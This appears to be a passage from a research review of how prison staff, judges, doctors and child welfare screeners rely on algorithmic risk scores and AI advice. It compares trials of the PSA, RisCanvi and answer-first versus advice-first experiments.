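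The two sets of figures measure different things. The 16.7% in the first experiment is the share of people who accepted a deliberately wrong assessment. The 3.2% is the share of all RisCanvi assessments that staff changed, whether the tool was right or wrong. If the tool's rating were reasonable in 97% of cases, staff would be right to change about 3%. A fair comparison would require data on how often staff accept ratings that conflict with clear evidence in a prisoner's file.

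Agudo and colleagues suggest that staff should disagree with RisCanvi more often, because only 18% of the people it classifies as risky go on to reoffend. The other 82% do not reoffend, but staff could not have used that figure to identify them in advance. According to AlgorithmWatch, the same official data gave the tool a sensitivity of 77% (the share of reoffenders it rated medium or high) and a specificity of 57% (the share of other people it rated low). Together, these figures imply that about 11% of all the prisoners reoffended, and about 5% of those rated low. The tool therefore did separate people by risk, even though most of those it rated medium or high did not reoffend. The data are also old, and one of the tool's creators told Euronews (2024) that the tool had changed substantially since 2015.

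The 3.2% may understate how often staff disagree with the tool. For *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, Alemán Aróstegui (2023) conducted 20 interviews with people involved in prison decisions, including staff at two prisons. Staff said the rating sometimes differed from their team's view of a prisoner, but several did not change it when this happened. Some thought the rating was unimportant, and others saw no reason to change it if the information behind it was correct. An official who used the ratings to make decisions said staff corrected them less often than they should.

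Staff can also change a rating without overriding it. RisCanvi's full version uses 43 risk factors, and staff must decide whether each one is present. One of the two supervisors Alemán Aróstegui interviewed said that when she disagreed with a result, she first checked whether she could justify changing any of these decisions. She overrode the rating only if that did not work. Two staff members said that people sometimes worded the evidence to make a particular answer more likely. In such cases the rating ends up matching the staff's judgment, and the records show no override.

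This makes it hard to say which order in the experiments RisCanvi resembles. Agudo and colleagues treat it as advice-first, since staff see the tool's rating before confirming or changing it. But by then staff have gone through the prisoner's history factor by factor, which the advice-first participants had not done. Staff have not, however, recorded their own overall judgment. The supervisor who signs off the rating often works alone because of time pressure and may never have met the prisoner.

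Frequent agreement could also be justified if the tool is as good as the people using it. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist in Barcelona who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. One of the supervisors told Alemán Aróstegui that the few changes she had made all raised the risk level. More overrides like these would keep more people in prison for longer without necessarily making the ratings more accurate.

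Some errors in RisCanvi would be difficult for staff to detect however carefully they read a file. Martínez Garay reports on 2,514 people released in 2016, whom researchers followed for five years. Among those with neither a mental disorder nor a substance problem, RisCanvi had rated 2.7% as high risk for violent reoffending, and 3.4% returned to prison for a violent offence. Among those with a mental disorder but no substance problem, it had rated 25.3% as high risk, and 7.3% returned. The second group was about twice as likely to return but more than nine times as likely to have a high rating.

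Martínez Garay considers this a sign that the tool overestimates the risk for people with mental disorders. The evidence is limited, because only about 38 people in the second group had a high rating. If she is right, staff could not detect the problem from a single file, because a mental disorder might seem like a good reason for a high rating. They would need to know how the tool had performed for similar prisoners, and she found no mention of the issue in earlier published reports on RisCanvi.

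## Judges using pretrial scores in court

Judges who see a pretrial risk score often decide against it. In randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah, showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) increased their agreement with its recommendations by only about six percentage points. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges who overrode a tool's recommendations did worse than the tool would have done alone. The researchers in these studies did not alter any scores, so their results show how judges treat ordinary, imperfect advice and are only indirect evidence of how judges treat advice that is badly wrong.

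### From a score to a recommendation

The PSA's scoring rules are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction adds its own decision-making framework (Imai, Shin and colleagues 2026, *Triage Score*). This framework is a set of rules that converts the two scores and the violence flag into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring.

The scores are predictions, but the recommendation also depends on a local choice about how much risk to accept. The same scores could therefore lead to a recommendation of release in one county and cash bail in another.

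### The Dane County trial

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history used to produce them. Otherwise the judge received no PSA. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, and the same judge decided cases in both groups.

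The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. This choice did not fully determine whether the defendant was released, because some people paid their bail and others with a signature bond stayed in jail because another authority wanted to hold them.

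*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Without the PSA printout, the judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations slightly more than 30% of the time. In most of these disagreements, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. With the printout, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points (margin of error about four points), so the judge still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases.

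Agreement with a tool is a poor measure of its influence. The judge agreed with nearly 70% of the recommendations without seeing them, presumably because the judge considered many of the same facts the tool uses. Showing the judge the recommendations reduced disagreements by less than a fifth.

The printout also left the overall use of cash bail almost unchanged, at about 25% of cases in each group. Agreement still rose, so judges must have switched about three in every hundred defendants from a signature bond to cash bail, and about as many the other way.

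### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of decision as mistakes: a signature bond for someone who then had a new arrest, and cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. The records show the first kind but nobody can observe the second. Because assignment was random, the researchers could still estimate how the PSA changed the total number of mistakes. The counts that Imai and colleagues published in 2020, from a slightly earlier version of the data, illustrate the method.

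| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Because assignment was random, about the same share of each group would probably have had no new arrest on a signature bond. Of these people, those given a signature bond appear in the second row and those given cash bail are hidden in the third. The second row is 0.7 percentage points larger with the PSA, so the hidden mistakes in the third row should be about 0.7 points smaller. The visible mistakes in the first row fell by 1.1 points, so mistakes fell by a little under two points in total.

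A change of that size could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error from these counts is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who call their estimates relatively precise, also found no significant change in either kind of mistake after adjusting for the defendants' characteristics. On balance, the printout changed only about six decisions in a hundred, so even if every change had corrected a mistake, the improvement would have been smaller than the seven-point margin. The interim result is better evidence that the printout changed little than that its advice was bad.

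The PSA's performance without a judge is harder to measure because the PSA never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits. If the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the records show whether the person was arrested again. The outcome is missing when the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail. Assuming that all of these people would have been arrested again gives one limit, and assuming that none would gives the other. The judge was seldom stricter than the PSA, so the limits were close enough to be useful.

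In this analysis, following the PSA every time would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, with no clear reduction in the other kind of mistake. The judge was not necessarily better at predicting arrests. The best cutoff depends on how much each kind of mistake matters, as in the experiment where Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues varied the payments.

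If unnecessary cash bail counts as much as a new arrest on a signature bond, cash bail is the better choice only when the chance of such an arrest is above 50%. About a quarter of the defendants had a new arrest, so probably few were above that cutoff. Cash bail for someone with a 40% risk would count as a mistake six times out of ten, even if the 40% was exactly right. The PSA's poor result may therefore reflect the strictness of Dane County's framework rather than errors in the scores.

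Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied how heavily each kind of error counted. The judge's unaided decisions were clearly preferable to the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by an arrest. At lower ratios, neither was clearly better.

The 2020 analysis found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. Among non-white women, for example, the judge required cash bail in 17 of 81 cases without the PSA and 6 of 73 with it. These groups are small, and comparing enough of them will produce some differences by chance. The analysis found no substantial effect on racial differences.

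### A larger effect in Utah

The Utah trial that Imai and colleagues reported in 2026 covered 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The researchers randomised by defendant, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges made the first decision from a file, with no hearing and no lawyers. The file contained the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, the results of any criminal history search the judge chose to run and, for about half of the defendants, the PSA. The trial excluded people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read.

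Utah's judges were much stricter than the PSA's recommendations. In the table, "release" means release without cash bail, and the last row is 100% minus the published figures.

| Recommendation and decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge required cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
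| Release not recommended, judge did not release | 29.0% | 30.3% |

When the PSA recommended release, judges released 20% of defendants without seeing the recommendation and 28% after seeing it. Judges' overall agreement with the PSA rose from about 42% to 48%, almost the same change as in Dane County.

Imai and colleagues also give the share of each group who had a new arrest within two years, which allows us to apply the Dane County measure. For every 1,000 defendants, the PSA led judges to release about 53 more people without cash bail. About 8 more released defendants had a new arrest, and about 45 more had none. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the rate of mistakes fell by about 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

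By this measure, the PSA improved decisions in Utah. That conclusion would not hold if a release followed by an arrest were considered more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail, but there were too few extra arrests to estimate that threshold precisely.

Imai and colleagues object that a measure of this kind treats cash bail as correct for everyone who would have had a new arrest after release, even if bail would not have prevented it. They distinguish four kinds of defendant: those who would have no new arrest either way, those whose new arrest cash bail would prevent, those who would have a new arrest only if the judge imposed cash bail, and those who would have one either way. Because nobody can tell which kind a particular defendant is, the researchers estimated average results under many assumptions about the harm done by bail and crime, rather than giving a single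 verdict. Their estimates relied on having seen everything in the judges' files. The more harm they assigned to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA came out better.

The Utah trial is evidence that the PSA affects judges' decisions. In Dane County, the shifts towards stricter and more lenient decisions cancelled out. In Utah, the judge was stricter than the recommendation in more than nine in ten disagreements, so a similar increase in agreement led to noticeably more releases. Both places used the same scoring rules, so a county's framework and the habits of its judges may matter more than the scores.

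Judges in the trial required cash bail in most cases where the PSA recommended release and no lawyer argued against it. The trial therefore also provides no evidence that judges deferred to the PSA because they had little other information.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

The two trials show how the PSA changed decisions on average, but not whether individual judges knew when to depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw another tool's score and recommendation. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that between October 2016 and March 2020 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

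A judge may override a recommendation because they accept more or less risk than the tool's designers, or because they think the score is wrong for that defendant. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 75% of defendants with a rule that released the 75% with the lowest scores. If the judge differed from the tool only in leniency, both would have the same rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). A judge who predicted misconduct better than the tool would have a lower rate.

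The comparison required an estimate of misconduct among people whom the tool would have released but the judge detained. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. For defendants with scores below a given cutoff, they measured how misconduct varied with judges' release rates, then extended the pattern to an imaginary judge who released them all. They repeated this for cutoffs that matched the real judges' release rates. Extending a pattern beyond the data is risky, but the results were similar across several ways of doing it and several definitions of misconduct.

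On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool's, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin to decide whom to override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that there were 62 judges, so the 10% who beat the tool were about six people.

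The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in its data. They were similar to the other judges in age, politics and experience, but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The successful judges seem to have stood out because of how they used information that the tool lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the tool's data. The successful judges did better than their imitations, so the other information they considered must have helped. The remaining judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that they would have improved by ignoring everything outside the tool's data.

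The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors that predicted more. They also released fewer unrelated defendants after hearing that a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony. The largest drop was roughly 12 percentage points, and the successful judges showed no such drop. In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

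These results are compatible with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA alone, because a tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still give recommendations that lead to more mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's actual recommendations, which were stricter. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so differences in strictness didn't affect their comparison.

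Most judges in the mid-Atlantic study relied on the tool too little, or at least ignored it in the wrong cases. Lay participants in Green and Chen's experiments also did worse than they would have by copying the score.

### A recommendation without a new score

Judges in all three places received a score and a recommendation together, so it is unclear which one affected their decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the two by studying a change in Kentucky law. Judges there set bail by phone within a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. The officer could also tell them whether an older tool rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The tool still calculated risk the same way, and judges could reject the recommendation by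 giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The law's recommendation affected judges' decisions even though they already knew the rating, so it mattered for more than the information it carried. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff for high risk, which was 14 on a scale from 0 to 24. Before the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points equals about 40% of the rate at which people who scored exactly 14 avoided money bail, which was 16%.

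The law also required judges to consider the rating, which some may have ignored before, and this could explain part of the change. Albright estimates that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases, and attributes an increase of 30% to 40% near the cutoff to the recommendation itself. A second check covered people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges had little need for a rating to see that these people were low risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

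Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a released person commits a crime, the judge can say that the law recommended release. Other explanations fit the results. Judges may have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk to tolerate, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for rejecting it.

If Albright is right, small errors in a score near a cutoff could greatly affect judges' decisions. In Kentucky, one point could add or remove a recommendation of release, and a judge who follows the recommendation as protection from blame has less reason to check the score behind it. Experiments that show participants only a percentage, as Green and Chen's did, would miss this effect.

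### When judges cite the score

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, each of which used a different tool. Many judges doubted the scores' accuracy but used them anyway when short of time or information. One said the score was most helpful when he had run into court without having read the file. Another paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle less useful.

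This pattern is worrying if a score is wrong. A judge who uses the score because they have no time to read the file will not notice that the score conflicts with it, and a clerical error can easily produce the extreme scores that judges find most informative.

Judges also described discounting scores that seemed too high or too low. One objected to a 62-year-old's high score because it came from a long criminal record, when the current charge was possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. The same judge complained that the tool ignored weapons and victims, and Esthappan later watched the judge detain a man with a low score because the man had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

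The law often allows judges to consider how serious a charge is, but seriousness can be a poor guide to risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail decisions tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. When a score looks wrong to a judge, the reason may therefore be that the judge is giving too much weight to the charge, a habit the score could help to correct.

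Esthappan's interviews support Albright's explanation. Judges feared news coverage of a crime by someone they had released, but nobody held them to account for detaining a person who would have caused no trouble. They could use a score to defend their decisions. Esthappan argues that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Some also cited them to justify leniency, including one judge who did so when a victim wanted the defendant locked up.

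A judge who cites a score in court may have decided first and looked for support afterwards, so the citation does not prove that the score affected the decision. Interviews cannot settle this either, because people can misjudge how much a score influenced them, as participants did in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues.

### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. They point to frequent overrides, the lack of a clear effect in Dane County, and Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, which found that a tool's influence declined over time. Their review mainly covers research published up to 2025 and does not discuss the Utah trial.

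The conclusion reasonably describes the PSA's average influence, since seeing it changed only a small share of decisions in both trials. The Utah judges rejected most of its recommendations to release, so they could hardly have let it replace their own judgment.

The review's other claim, that risk tools have had very modest effects, is less well supported. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with such tools, which would lower a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%. However, more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect may be much smaller. The effects Albright found in Kentucky were also more than modest, although they concern a recommendation that the legislature had written into law.

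A high override rate is weak evidence against overreliance because it does not show which recommendations the judge rejected. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations rest on a clerical error, and a judge overrides 30 of the 100 at random. On average, the judge will reject 27 sound recommendations and follow 7 of the 10 faulty ones. An observer who saw only the 30% override rate might think the judge was exercising independent judgment.

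In one mid-Atlantic city, the judges who beat the tool overrode it about as often as those who did worse than a coin flip, so no one could have told the two groups apart by their override rates. The less successful judges apparently relied on the tool too little in many cases, but they may also have followed it in cases where a better judge would have seen a reason not to.

A low override rate would be equally hard to interpret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in Dane County followed the PSA 70% of the time when they had it, but their decisions matched it about as often before they saw it. Measuring the PSA's influence requires comparing decisions made with and without it.

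None of these studies deliberately gave judges false scores. The closest evidence from real judges comes from sentencing guidelines, which recommend a punishment based on the offence and the person's record. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommendation. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave, even though the judges had the case in front of them. However, a judge may feel more bound by sentencing guidelines than by a risk score.

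Researchers might be able to do something similar with the Dane County records. Staff there calculated the PSA by searching online records, so some scores are probably wrong, both in cases where the judge saw the printout and in cases where the judge did not. Researchers could recalculate the scores to find the errors, then compare the judge's decisions in the two groups to see how much a wrong score influenced a real judge. Because the printout included the criminal history behind each score, the comparison would also test whether the judge noticed the errors.

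## Why the experiments disagree about order

Three studies randomly assigned laypeople to answer before or after seeing a score or an AI assessment. Green and Chen found a very small benefit from answering first, Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in accuracy, and Agudo and colleagues reported a large benefit. The results mostly agree when people's final answers are compared. Experiments outside the courts suggest that answering first can still protect people from wrong advice if they have other evidence of the error.

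| | Green and Chen | Fogliato and colleagues | Agudo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event judged | Missed court date or new arrest before trial | New arrest within three years | Guilt of a past crime |
| How the advice was wrong | Outcome misses | Outcome misses | Contradicted assessments in a third of cases |
| Response scale | 0% to 100% in steps of ten | 0% to 100%, plus yes or no | High, medium or low (0 to 100 for some answers in the second experiment) |
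| Feedback on outcomes | None in the two conditions compared | Only in 14 practice cases, before any scores | None |
| Answers compared | Final answers | Final answers | Answers before the advice against answers after it; also answers with the advice on screen |
| Result (answer-first against score-first) | Brier reward of 0.782 against 0.774 | 57.6% against 57.4% right | First experiment: 66.2% against 36.8% accurate; with the advice on screen, 43.2% against 34.2% |

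### First answers and final answers

The largest difference in the table, 66.2% against 36.8%, is between people who had not yet seen the wrong advice and people who had. The other two studies compared answers that both groups gave after seeing the score.

A trial with doctors shows how much this choice matters. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4. One group gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's analysis, and the other saw the analysis first. The next table adds the trial's results to those of the three earlier studies.

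| Study and measure | Answer-first, before advice | Answer-first, after advice | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, Brier reward | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| Fogliato and colleagues, accuracy | 56.7% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| Agudo and colleagues, accuracy with wrong advice on screen | 66.2% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnostic score | 75% | 82% | 85% |

The first and last columns suggest that answering first greatly helped Agudo and colleagues' participants but lowered the doctors' scores by ten points. The results differ because the quality of the advice differed. The AI system in the medical trial scored 87% on its own, so doctors who answered before seeing its analysis lacked useful information. Agudo and colleagues' participants were better off answering before they saw a wrong assessment of guilt.

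The last two columns are the fair test of order, and they differ much less. The differences in the medical trial and in Agudo and colleagues' experiment were not statistically significant. But the doctors who saw the AI system's analysis first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 16%.

In the medical trial, the AI system could read the doctor's answer before giving its own when the doctor went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the system did. Its second opinion was therefore less independent. This complication does not arise with pretrial risk scores, which come from a defendant's records and do not depend on the judge's opinion.

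Most of the apparent conflict disappears when only comparable results are compared. This does not explain why Green and Chen found a small gain where Fogliato and colleagues found none, or why people in the Fogliato experiment ended up closer to the score when they answered before seeing it.

### Learning from earlier scores

Green and Chen's participants who answered before seeing the score may have learned from the scores of earlier defendants, since their first answers improved during the pretrial task. Across the pretrial and loan tasks, Green and Chen found significant improvement over time in only one other condition, although most conditions showed people a score for every case. This suggests that committing to an answer first helped people learn, but people who see the score from the start can simply follow it, which leaves them less room to improve.

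The practice cases and instructions had already shown Fogliato and colleagues' participants how common rearrests were, so they had less left to learn from the scores. This could explain why answering before seeing the scores did not improve their accuracy. However, their estimates were still too high on average, so they could have learned from the scores to guess lower. The difference in how the experiments measured performance may matter more, since guessing lower can raise a Brier reward without changing any yes-or-no answers.

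In that experiment, people who answered before seeing the score ended up closer to it than people who saw it immediately. Learning does not explain the difference, because the two groups gave similar answers in the final case, when everyone saw the score immediately.

It also explains Agudo and colleagues' results poorly. Each of their cases had its own crime and witnesses, so an assessment of one defendant gave no information about the next defendant. Participants never learned whether the AI system had been right, and in the first experiment they saw only two assessments before the wrong one.

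### Pressure to revise

Being asked to answer again may prompt people to change their answer, which could explain why the answer-first group in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment ended up closer to the score. People in that group said they had revised their risk estimates in 58.9% of cases, compared with 35.7% in the score-first group. This comparison is only suggestive, because the score-first group had no recorded estimate to revise.

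The same pressure could raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the advice is right. Moving towards a sound score tends to raise the Brier reward, which could account for some of Green and Chen's small gain. Accuracy fell in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, which fits with participants moving towards wrong assessments.

The screen that showed the advice may have made the fall larger. On it, people had to confirm or modify the AI system's assessment rather than their own earlier answer, so anyone who wanted to keep an answer that conflicted with the assessment had to click "modify" and select it again.

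If being asked twice fully explained the effect of order, order should stop mattering when both groups answer twice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, ran such an experiment with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Yan randomly assigned 80 people to answer first, 80 to see the AI recommendation first and 80 to work without AI. Yan then removed people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, which left 218 in the main analysis.

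Each participant read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. An answer counted as accurate only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. Each participant in the two groups with AI received six correct recommendations and six that contained a deliberate error. The answer-first group answered, saw the recommendation and answered again. The recommendation-first group saw the recommendation, answered, read a neutral prompt to look at the scenario again, and gave a final answer.

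| Final answers | Answer-first | Recommendation-first |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading recommendation in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Accurate, correct recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The first two differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the third was not. When the advice was misleading, the recommendation-first group also did worse than people without AI, while the answer-first group did about as well as people without AI. When the advice was correct, both groups did better than people without AI. Answering first seems to have prevented most of the harm from misleading advice without stopping people from using good advice.

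Both groups answered twice, so the number of answers cannot explain this result. Pressure to revise should have made the result less likely, because only the answer-first group saw new advice between its answers.

The practical benefit of answering first would depend on how often the advice was wrong, which was half the time in the experiment. By the averages in the table, answering first would improve overall accuracy if more than about 6% of recommendations were wrong. Yan's estimates, adjusted for differences in participants' earlier performance, suggest a larger loss of accuracy when the advice is correct, which raises the threshold to roughly 22%. Both figures are imprecise because the size of that loss is uncertain.

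*First Impressions* (2026) also counts against a general tendency for people to revise their opinions. It found that AI summaries of user reviews influenced opinions most when people read them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinions at all after reading a summary. The experiment measured opinions, so it cannot show which order made people more accurate.

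People's confidence in their first answer may matter more than being asked the question twice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from an AI system's. People adopted the AI system's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. There were only 27 participants, but the pattern is plausible. Someone who has read five facts about a defendant has little reason to be confident and may readily move towards any score, even a wrong one.

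### Evidence that exposes the error

Answering before seeing the advice can protect people from wrong advice only if the evidence behind their answer is good enough to make them doubt it. Neither Green and Chen nor Fogliato and colleagues planted errors for people to detect, which helps explain why order made so little difference in their experiments.

De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks from predictive ones. In diagnosis, the answer already exists and a person can in principle find it. Predictions of someone's behaviour always involve some uncertainty, so a person who disagrees with a score cannot be sure that either is wrong. Most studies of people following wrong automated advice have used diagnostic tasks, such as finding faults in aircraft systems or identifying illnesses. Their results may therefore overstate how easily a judge could spot a bad prediction.

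Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that answering first helped in a task with a checkable answer, identifying the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who answered before seeing wrong AI advice performed better than people who saw the advice first, and followed it less often, though they still followed it some of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggested that having to answer first makes people think more analytically. The participants could also draw on what they already knew about food, whereas few people know how often defendants with a given record miss court.

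Yan's scenarios also contained evidence against the misleading advice. In one, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes, finished tasks and took part in other ways. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, as if the student's silence showed a lack of engagement. A participant who had already thought about the notes and the completed tasks had a reason to reject it. Yan chose scenarios in which experts agreed on the best response, so the results may not apply to classroom decisions where the evidence is less clear.

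Doctors also have their own evidence to compare with advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Those who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and those who received no advice were the least accurate. Physicians who diagnosed first were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice than those who received the advice together with the clinical information. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted them, apparently because they had studied the case more thoroughly.

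This seems to conflict with the trial by Everett and colleagues, which found no overall advantage for doctors who answered first. The trial's AI system outscored unaided doctors by 12 percentage points, so the doctors had fewer errors to catch and more to gain from following it. Even so, among doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's advice and rose in 36%.

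Agudo and colleagues' results are the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. The witness statements clearly contradicted the wrong assessments, yet answering first did not clearly protect people from them. The first experiment was small enough to have missed a benefit as large as Yan's, but the second was probably large enough to detect one. If answering first had raised accuracy by 16 percentage points in each case, and the cases were independent, the share of people who were right in all three cases with wrong advice would have risen by about 27 points. The data are compatible with a gain of at most about 13 points.

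People also gave up correct answers at different rates in the two studies. At least 23% of Agudo and colleagues' answer-first group did so in the first experiment, while Yan's participants did so in 10.3% of cases with misleading advice. The confirm-or-modify screen may be part of the reason. Agudo and colleagues also offered "medium" as a compromise, which many people chose. Yan's participants had to choose a specific plan and a reason for it, which may have made them examine the evidence more closely and left no obvious halfway answer. Neither study tested these features separately.

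### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

The study of Allegheny County's child welfare hotline by De-Arteaga and colleagues shows how experienced staff responded to scores that really were wrong, though it did not vary the order of advice. In August 2016 the county gave its call screeners a tool that estimates each child's chance of being placed outside the home and chance of being reported again. The tool shows the highest of these results for any child, on a scale from 1 to 20.

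If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against it. After the county discovered the technical fault in the calculations, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores screeners had seen up to December 2017 with recalculated ones. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate and those connected to an open investigation.

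| Reports | Share that screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

Screeners were less likely to send a report for investigation when its mandatory label was a mistake, and about twice as likely to send one with a middling score when that score understated the risk. The investigations support their judgment. When screeners sent reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15 for investigation, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases with understated scores and in 15% of the rest.

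The screeners took some account of the tool. Among reports whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards. The share of all reports sent for investigation stayed at about 45%.

Having a full file gave people incomplete protection, and did not protect them equally against scores that were too high and scores that were too low. Screeners still sent 57% of the wrongly labelled reports for investigation, and it is unclear how many they would have sent without the label. Overstated scores made little difference to their decisions except among the highest scores. By contrast, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the Maryland judges who received the miscalculated sentencing recommendations described in the previous section tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly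 too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline screeners investigated high-risk reports about equally often whether the displayed score was correct or far too low. This finding calls for caution because it is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived, since a report with a very low score would not have had the mandatory label. Also, most displayed scores were at or near the correct figure, so there may have been too few badly understated scores for a precise comparison.

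The recalculated scores may also have included information that the county learned after the call, such as a change in who it believed had harmed the child. If an investigation turned up information that raised the score, the screener would seem to have caught an error that nobody could have seen during the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

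### What the call screeners knew

The screeners heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use. They could also search hundreds of details about the children and adults involved, including criminal history and past contact with child welfare services. When the fault removed a family's history from the calculation, the correct history was still in the county's records, so a screener could notice that a family with several earlier reports had a surprisingly low score.

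The online participants who predicted arrests and missed court dates had no such check, because they saw only a short profile and the tool had already used nearly all of it. If a fault had corrupted a score, they could have compared the score only with their own rough estimate from that profile.

The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the tool, so they knew how to interpret the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well. Making their own decision before seeing the score might give new staff some of the same practice, but the study did not test this.

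The tool displayed only a score, without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think listing those facts might have helped screeners notice the fault or led them to trust the list and stop checking the original records. A judge could likewise treat the PSA's list of factors as a substitute for reading the criminal record.
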